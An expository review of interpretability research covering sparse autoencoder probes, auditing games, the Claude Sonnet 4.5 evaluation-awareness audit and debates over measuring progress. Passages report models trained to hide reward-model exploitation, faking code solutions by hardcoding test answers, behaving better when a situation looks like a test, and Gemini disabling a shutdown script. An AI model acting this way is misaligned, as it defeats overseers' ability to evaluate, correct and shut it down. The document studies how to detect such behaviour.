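An AUROC of 0.95 means that a probe scores a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one in about one of every 20 pairs. The dense probe on the original activations does so in about one of every 1,000. Even a probe with access to the whole reconstruction lost accuracy, so the SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent, and having too few latents was only part of the sparse probes' problem.

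The public SAEs were trained on general text, which might have made them worse on chat prompts. Finetuning them on chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. "Harmful intent" may also be a mixture of too many concepts for a small set of latents to express, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Or the SAE may represent quirks of the dataset as clearly as signs of harm, so restricting a probe to a few latents would not keep it from relying on those quirks.

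The latents did help the researchers clean the data. One of the best latents at separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. Removing such differences before the final comparison also helped the dense probe, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed. However, the researchers thought they could plausibly have found these flaws in other ways, given more time.

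After these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. Other groups had found similar weaknesses when using SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them, and the probing test alone would not have persuaded the team. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where SAEs beat baselines should not be so hard to find. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and planned to keep them as one tool among several.

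### A wider set of tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, so their results don't depend on a single task that might suit SAEs badly. Some questions were easy to state, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Others were harder, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B, and the main ones also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

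For each dataset, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and small neural networks, that worked directly on the activations. The researchers picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection.

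With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding options can lower the score because a probe may do best on the validation data by luck. The researchers were at first excited when SAEs won on some very noisy datasets, but they had chosen those winners by test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better.

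They expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions, where a dense probe has trouble learning the concept.

| Difficulty | How the researchers created it | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little data | between 2 and 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | between 5% and 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half the training labels flipped | no average gain over logistic regression |
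| Unfamiliar data | eight datasets with changes such as a new language | often worse than logistic regression |

One of the failures on unfamiliar data involved a latent for mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description was accurate for the English examples, but the latent tracked a narrower concept than the researchers wanted.

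SAEs did better at exposing bad data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent repeatedly responded to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". A vote by three language models differed from the label on 25% of 1,000 sentences from the collection. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did, presumably because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels. In another dataset, a latent that mainly responded to punctuation separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

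The researchers could also find both problems with logistic regression, by looking at the texts it scored highest. But they noticed the problems first through SAEs, and Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, say that existing SAE tools made the work considerably easier. They also suspect that their baseline would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in a dataset. A benchmark that limited investigation time might therefore favour SAEs, even where an ordinary probe could eventually find the same thing.

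### The network's categories and ours

A commenter on that post objected that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison. A dictionary containing every feature the network represents at one layer, in its simplest form and without error, would be extremely valuable for studying how the network works. It might still do badly on the 113 datasets, because the network may have no feature for "appeared on the front page". A dense probe could make up for this by combining many weakly related features, but a sparse probe can use only a few.

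The size of this handicap depends on how many features a label involves. Suppose a label depends on the sum of $n$ independent cues of equal strength, each with its own latent. The sum of any $k$ of them has a correlation with the full sum of

$$r = \sqrt{k/n}$$

With 100 cues, a probe on 16 latents would reach a correlation of only 0.4, even if every latent were perfect. A probe on 128 latents could include all 100 cues. Since Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes of that size, the objection applies only to labels that depend on even more features, or on features the network does not represent linearly at that layer.

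The commenter also pointed out that the study used the same layer for every task. A concept might have its own latent in an earlier or later layer, and a dense probe can cope better when the chosen layer lacks one. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted that this would make a big difference.

Another reply is that the results are consistent with the idea that latents capture the network's own categories rather than the ones people want. If so, a contest on labelled concepts would measure how well the two sets of categories match. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a way to study networks, but it doesn't help a person who wants a filter for harmful requests. That person has already chosen the category, so a probe is more useful to them than an accurate list of the network's categories. The reply included a call for evidence from tasks where knowing the network's own categories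 would help.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that such tasks exist and that SAEs do well on them. They divide tasks by whether the concept is known at the start. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept, such as "dogs" or "sycophancy", and the method has to act on it. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question and uses the method to find a concept that answers it.

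One of their examples is finding out what makes readers click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than alternatives such as prompting a language model directly or counting phrases, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is an author of both papers, so a comparison by another group would be welcome.

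Their other main example concerns how a language model writes a rhyme. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the second ended in "rabbit". Right after the first line, before the model had written any of the second, a latent for "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model had planned its ending in advance, and interventions supported that interpretation. (The study used a close relative of SAEs.)

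Peng and colleagues point out that discovery tolerates unreliable latents better than detection does, as long as someone checks the results. If a latent for protests misses half the headlines about protests, a filter built on it will miss them too. Someone looking for hypotheses can take the word "protests", label the headlines directly and check whether the pattern holds, without using the latent again.

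### Auditing games

Auditing games test discovery in a setting closer to AI safety. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to find out what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model so that others could test their own methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

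The teams' success shows that an investigation can uncover a hidden objective, but a game with four teams can't measure how much each tool contributed. People also can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can start from scratch as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users and secret loyalty to a country. The four versions combined two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

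The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of tool and target 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another language model to write many varied prompts in unusual formats, such as raw text for the target to continue, and didn't look inside the network. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target.

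They did help in one case. Some models had learned to criticise AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. For a version that was relatively easy to audit, the results were:

| Agent's tools | Successful runs out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Chat and SAE latents | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracles | 14 |
| Chat and generated openings for the target's reply | 15 |
| Chat and generated text for the target to continue | 15 |

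Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, where it found the bias. This is the kind of success over chat alone that Peng and colleagues describe, but it is the weakest result in the table when compared with the other tools.

In another case, the target faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. SAE latents about the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for hardcoded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can supply relevant evidence without improving the investigation. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the latents, so these results measure the SAE and the agent together.

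Another limitation is that the targets are artificial. Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they improve on a baseline agent, says that results can vary significantly with how the target learned its behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the results apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

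In *AuditBench*, the agent did not know the hidden behaviours in advance, and good prompting still found more of them than SAEs did. This is evidence against the simple claim that SAEs do worse than other methods at detection and better at discovery. The distinction is more defensible as advice about where to try SAEs, because they beat the alternatives at discovery in the headline study and beat chat alone on the regulation models.

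### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used internal directions to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. One test gave the model 100 scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them. But more than 80% of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real.

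In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers tested this by subtracting directions related to evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One, for example, was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

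Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also increased misbehaviour, to at most 8–9%. The often-quoted rise from 0% to about 8% comes from that maximum, and most directions had a smaller effect, between 0% and 5%. With only 100 scenarios, a result of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE latents at the same strength, which produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any intervention.

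Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

SAE latents had no clear advantage over the directions from prompt pairs. In longer simulated conversations, Anthropic singled out two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. One was the "fake or suspicious content" latent, and the other came from the "fictional" and "real" prompts. If the two methods work equally well, prompt pairs are preferable because they need two sentences and no compute-intensive training run. The comparison was not controlled, though, because the researchers scaled all the latents to the same length but left the prompt-pair directions at different lengths, so they steered the model more strongly with some directions than with others.

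The researchers also used SAEs in the audit to compare latents' activity at different stages of training. Several latents, including "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, which indicated that the network's internal response to such tests had changed during training. This comparison is closer to discovery than the steering experiment is, although the researchers already had a reason to look for evaluation awareness because of the model's own remarks.

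Anthropic seems to have continued using SAEs in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" and describes how researchers used gradients to find the ones that influenced behaviour. Continued use suggests that the auditors find latents helpful, but comparing them with auditors who do the same job without latents would give stronger evidence.

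### Whether useful features are real

Whether a feature is useful and whether it is a unit of the network are separate questions. The dense probe for harmful intent is probably the most useful direction in these studies, but Smith and colleagues say it may capture a mix of many concepts. In the headline study, a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis about readers, whether or not the network uses it. There are excellent grounds for considering the sines and cosines in the modular addition network real, but people can already add two numbers without them.

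Success on a task can still be evidence that a feature is real if success would be unlikely otherwise, and failure can be evidence against it if a real feature would probably have succeeded. Suppose we think real features would beat a linear probe 60% of the time and artefacts 40% of the time. If we start out undecided, a loss lowers the probability that the features are real only from 50% to 40%. If the figures were 90% and 10%, a loss would lower it to 10%. Smith and colleagues started closer to the second view, but after the experiment they were less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This makes their result weaker evidence about whether latents are real, though it is still good evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful requests.

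A filter for harmful requests can work well even if its direction is an arbitrary mixture, but some uses require the researcher to be right about what a direction represents. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is one example, because Anthropic concluded from it that evaluation awareness had been partly responsible for the model's good behaviour. If the directions also contained something like "act ethically", subtracting them could have caused misbehaviour directly, and the experiment would provide little evidence about awareness. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considered it less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents' examples don't seem to concern ethics.

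Anthropic also checked whether the latents were involved in the model's behaviour without steering. The researchers collected ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four awareness latents predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This makes it less likely that these latents matter only when steered, but they explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

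## The share of a network that has been explained

The awareness latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be real features, but they account for only a small part of what the model does. Researchers usually report the percentage of a network they have explained, and that percentage depends heavily on what they count as 0%.

### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ with the crudest possible guess, which is that every activation equals the average activation $\bar{h}$:

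$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

This measure counts all variance in the activation equally, whether or not later layers use it. In the network that only has to tell eggs from cubes, half of the layer's variance is in colour and half is in shape. A dictionary that rebuilds only colour and one that rebuilds only shape each explain 50% of the variance, but the network classifies every picture correctly with the shape dictionary and does no better than chance with the colour dictionary.

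Loss recovered measures the effect on the output instead. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. Researchers run the model normally, then with one layer's activation set to zero, and then with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

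Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.3 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 6.7 of the 7.0-point increase, or about 96%.

Researchers can raise this score by letting more latents be active at once. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*) therefore reported it alongside the average number of active latents. Both designs they compared approached 100% when enough latents were active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) add that even a perfect score could be uninformative, since an infinitely large dictionary could give every activation its own latent.

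### The compute needed for the same loss

A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a loss of 10.0 is barely better than chance. Most of the drop from 10.0 to 3.0 comes from things that models trained with very little compute also learn, such as which words are common. The last few tenths take much more compute. If lowering the loss by 0.3 in this range takes ten times as much training compute, the model with the SAE inserted does no better than a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

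The same reconstruction, with its loss of 3.3, can therefore get very different scores (the losses here are invented):

| What counts as 0% | Loss at 0% | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The layer set to zero | 10.0 | 96% |
| The layer frozen at its average | 5.0 | 85% |
| A model trained with a tenth of the compute | 3.3 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing them. But GPT-4's loss was then only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Gao and colleagues considered the compute comparison the more natural measure.

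A later estimate for a much smaller model is similar. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) inserted an SAE into Pythia 160M and got a loss close to that of the same model after 10% of its training data. When they replaced one layer of neurons with a transcoder, the loss matched the model's after about 25%. These figures are rough, because the loss on their test prompts did not fall steadily during training. Both figures are also for changes to a single layer, and Paulo and Belrose expected that rewriting every layer of neurons would make the model unusable.

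In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that an explanation of a large model needs to recover about 99% of its performance, measured against a baseline that knows only the frequencies of words or word pairs. The participant's rough estimate, which they wanted to check, was that recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might cover only abilities that older, safer models already had.

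Another participant replies that GPT-4 is probably much better in a few places rather than slightly better everywhere. The average loss can't distinguish these cases. An average increase of 0.3 could mean an increase of 0.3 on every token, or of 3.0 on one token in ten, and an increase of 3.0 would cut the probability of the right token by a factor of 20. Researchers can check which it is by looking at the loss on each token, which would tell them more about safety than a more precise average.

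The participants also disagree about what causes the lost performance. Inserting a simplified activation can disturb later layers in ways largely unrelated to the explanation, for example by changing the scale of their inputs. The sceptic sees no reason to assume that this causes the loss, since an explanation that leaves out something important would have the same effect.

### What the remainder contains

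An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of an activation $h$ leaves an error, $h - \hat{h}$, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call dark matter in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested how much of this error a linear map could predict by finding a single matrix $B$ that makes $Bh$ as close as possible to the error on every input.

Missing features would leave errors that are easy to predict in this way. If a dictionary has latents for colour but none for shape, it rebuilds a red egg at (1, −1) as (1, 0), and the error is (0, −1). For every picture, the error is the shape coordinate, so a matrix that keeps this coordinate and sets the other to zero predicts the error exactly.

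In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Shrinkage could not explain this. If the reconstructions were merely too short, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation (a cosine of 1), but the cosine was only about 0.5.

In the middle layers, widening the dictionary while keeping the number of active latents fixed reduced the predictable error. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size, though it shrank somewhat in other layers. If the middle-layer trend continues, making dictionaries larger will eventually stop helping. Wider and narrower SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

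The nonlinear error worsens the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and descriptions of its latents were about five points less accurate. Those differences are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain many features.

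Part of the error could come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents, so the researchers kept the dictionary and used a slower, more careful search to choose the active latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network predicted some of the nonlinear part, so it has some structure that this SAE missed.

### Counting features

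The number of features in a catalogue doesn't measure coverage. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents, but nobody knows how many features Sonnet has, so the share covered can't be calculated, unlike the share of London boroughs.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and confirm that none of them is for deception. A participant in the forum dialogue thought that such a list would have to be about 99.9% complete. Researchers would also need a way to check that it was.

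### Replacing activations with their descriptions

Loss recovered tests whether the latents preserve the model's performance, and description scores test whether people can say what the latents respond to. An SAE could do well on both even if the parts that matter most for performance are badly described. In December 2025 Leo Gao, the lead author of the GPT-4 study, proposed a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would use the descriptions to simulate the activations, put the simulated values into the model and check that its performance does not drop.

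His team had tried a low-compute version on GPT-2 in 2024, with short patterns of tokens as descriptions. These preserved more of the model's performance than word pairs alone could explain. Paulo and Belrose ran the test with descriptions in English, using a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token. Given each latent's description and the text, Llama 3 8B predicted how active the latent would be on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers converted these predictions into activations and ran the rest of Pythia on them.

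The model performed about as well as it did with the layer's output set to zero, so the descriptions together added almost nothing to its performance.

The main reason was false alarms. A predictor that recognised every active latent and correctly rejected 99% of the inactive ones would score 0.995 on the detection test, which averages the two rates. But for every token, it would also wrongly report the other 1% of inactive latents, about 327, along with the 32 that are really active. In the experiment, the predictor rejected only about 80% of inactive latents, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token.

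Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms through calibration, replacing each prediction with the real activation of the same rank. If a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. Calibration also removed many correct predictions. Without it, the loss was much worse than when the layer was set to zero.

The result is slightly better than a score of zero suggests. When the calibration matched the real distribution of activations more closely, the rewritten model did better than the model with that layer zeroed. Replacing only the best-described latents also did less damage than replacing the same number at random. Llama 3 8B was a small model even then, and a stronger one might make better predictions, but no predictor can recover details that a one-sentence description leaves out.

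### Causal scrubbing

Gao's second test is for circuits. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each part represents. Researchers then replace each part's activation with its activation on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Parts that supposedly don't matter can take their values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

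Suppose a network has to name all four kinds of object, and someone claims that a layer represents only shape. Scrubbing replaces the activation for a red egg with the activation for a randomly chosen egg. Half of the time that egg is blue, and the network answers "blegg" instead of "regg". If the four kinds are equally common, the network gets half of the pictures wrong, so the claim fails. Ablating everything outside the layer would not expose the mistake, because the layer would keep its colour information. Ablation tests whether a set of parts is enough to do the task, while scrubbing also tests what researchers say those parts represent.

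Explanations that look convincing can turn out to account for only a small share of a component's contribution under such tests. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence: after "A B … A", they predict "B". A participant in the forum dialogue estimated that replacing these heads with code that does exactly this would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of their contribution to the model's performance. Another participant found this consistent with their own causal scrubbing results.

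According to Gao, every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can think of. He cites no experiments, so this is a summary of the field rather than a measurement. Paulo and Belrose's main result is consistent with it if zeroing the layer counts as a score of zero. The figure for induction heads is higher, but it covers only a few components, and Gao probably has more complete explanations in mind.

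A test that every method fails cannot show which method is improving. Gao therefore wants researchers to use weaker tests for now and make them stricter as methods improve. He also sees a problem with incentives, because a circuit that passes a stricter test can look no more impressive in a paper than one that passes an easier test.

### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the problem easier by changing the networks. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a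 concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value. On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

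The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit answers correctly. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit would wrongly treat the nested list as a flat one. The researchers found that the full network did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. A correct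 prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

In his December post, Gao compares these circuits with one that other researchers found in GPT-2 in 2022, which handles sentences where one of two people receives an object. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and does not explain the layers of neurons at all. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex.

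The newer study's ablation was also somewhat stricter. The 2022 study froze the parts outside the circuit at their average over sentences from the task, while the newer one used their average over all the training data. For example, every prompt in the quotation task contains an open string. An average over these prompts could still carry the information that a string is open, so the circuit could work without the parts that detect it. Averaging over all the training data removes most of that information. But Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

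The 2022 study explained an existing model, while the newer one built models that were meant to be easy to explain. Gao concedes that this makes the two harder to compare, but expects that researchers can extend the newer method to existing models. Sparse models can't simply replace ordinary ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same ability.

As a first step, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. These experiments show that the sparse model can supply directions for steering the ordinary one, but not that both use the same circuit.

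No one has explained more than a small share of even the sparse models. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and worked out each one by hand in about a day. Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* looks beyond selected circuits and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes a percentage of all weights misleading. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% of the network counts as explained even if none of the nonzero weights have been. The share of nonzero weights explained is more informative, but a weight can contribute differently to several circuits, and describing each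 weight does not explain how they work together.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Other researchers think the field should first learn to explain much smaller networks completely. In January 2026 they released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. They argue that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. At the time, they did not think the field was close to fully understanding the *AlgZoo* models. They think models with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to explain before anyone can fully explain a language model with billions.

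Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The modular addition network has 512 neurons and many more parameters than any model in AlgZoo, but researchers could explain most of it because its weights follow a few regular waves. A much smaller network without such regularity might have no explanation much shorter than the list of its weights.

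## Why judgements of progress differ

*AlgZoo* is more cautious than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", referring to the most advanced commercial models. Much the same research was available for both judgements.

A verdict on progress takes four steps, and people can disagree at each of them:

1. A feature is a certain kind of thing, such as a concept that people can describe or a variable in the network's algorithm.
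2. A certain test shows that researchers have found one.
3. A certain number of candidates, or a certain share of the network, passes the test.
4. That result means the field has come a certain distance towards its goal.

The first two steps alone can reverse a judgement of progress. An SAE for the network that only has to tell eggs from cubes might have one latent for each of the four kinds of object. All four latents have accurate descriptions, and together they explain all the variance. Researchers who define a feature as a describable concept would conclude that they have found four features and that the layer has no more to find. But the network's answer depends only on shape, and no latent represents shape alone, so researchers who define a feature as a variable in the network's algorithm would conclude that they have found none.

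The fourth step also needs a goal, because explaining 3% of a network might be enough to catch a particular fault but would be far too little to rule out every fault.

### Thirty million features

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, treats features as combinations of neurons that correspond to concepts people can understand, such as "genres of music that express discontent". He counts more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, the features counted cover at most about 3% of the model's concepts. The count also seems to include the largest dictionary's dead latents, which would make it an overcount.

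Amodei's optimism rests more on the pace of the work than on how much has been found so far. A year before he wrote, he says, nobody could identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its reasoning. By 2025, researchers could follow a model as it worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. They had found only a few such circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions. He also mentions an auditing game in which some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. From this he concludes that interpretability will probably become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic has an earlier target, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worries that extremely capable AI could arrive first.

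Amodei's comparison with a medical scan explains why a catalogue that is only 3% complete doesn't trouble him, since a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body. But doctors judge a scan by how many tumours it finds and how many false alarms it raises, and counting features or circuits measures neither. The later *AuditBench* experiments came closer to measuring these, and in them SAEs added little to what an agent could learn by chatting with the model. Amodei concedes that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value. His argument is therefore weakest at the fourth step, which treats a fast-growing catalogue as progress towards a reliable check-up. Anthropic was still using SAE latents in its audits in 2026, which fits his essay but doesn't show whether he would make the same bet today.

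### What reconstruction scores left open

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of almost completely reverse engineering networks and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. It had already given SAEs lower priority because of its disappointing results with probes for harmful requests.

The team's complaint is about the second step, the test. The team had adopted SAEs because they might give an interpretable representation of any activation, then spent much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. New designs did lower it, but in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* the team learned little about whether the original hope was justified. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely. Nobody could say what a smaller, nonzero error meant, or how small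 it had to be.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an important problem on the way to making advanced AI safe. It then looks for a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to catch a model that secretly pursues its own goals, the proxy task might be to find a goal that colleagues have planted in a model. A proxy task is good if success would make researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star. Lowering reconstruction error is a poor proxy task by that standard. Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts is a better one, because the experiment could disprove the team's prediction that SAEs would help. The experiment found that they did not.

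A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro is solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learns that it will be shut down before it finishes. It sometimes disables the terminal's shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers hypothesised that this apparent self-preservation was confusion over two instructions it could not both follow. If so, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. When they stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

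This explanation led to a prediction that came true, without anyone examining the model's activations. It may not extend to other models, because another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Still, the study would count as progress for someone who measures it by successful predictions, but not for someone who measures it by features, because the study identified none.

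The team has accordingly widened its field from work that both examines a model's internals and aims at understanding to work that does either. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 qualifies because the auditors used internal directions, although mainly to control the model's behaviour. The team fairly presents this audit as a leading success for interpretability as a field. It is also fair in counting the audit against SAEs as a method, because years of work on them had not produced better directions than a few pairs of prompts did.

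### For and against proxy tasks

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic liar. The team says researchers should keep looking for ways a measure could differ from the real goal, test on different data, and replace a measure that is no longer informative.

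That advice is sensible but hard to follow, because researchers use a proxy when they can't measure what they actually want to know. In the auditing game, for example, investigators could search the model's training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so some of the winning strategies amounted to a clever text search. The team admits it is unclear whether these strategies would work on a goal that a model had developed by itself.

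Reconstruction scores are also proxies, so Goodhart's law is not a reason to go back to them. On artificial data, some sparse autoencoders explained most of the variance but missed nearly all the true features. An outsider can at least understand what it means to fail at a practical task such as detecting harmful requests.

Another objection is that proxy tasks discourage basic science. One critic of the team asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, and had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. The team's advice is much stricter than that ten-year limit. It suggests that researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks before checking for signs of progress, and that they drop most projects that can't support any proxy task after a real effort.

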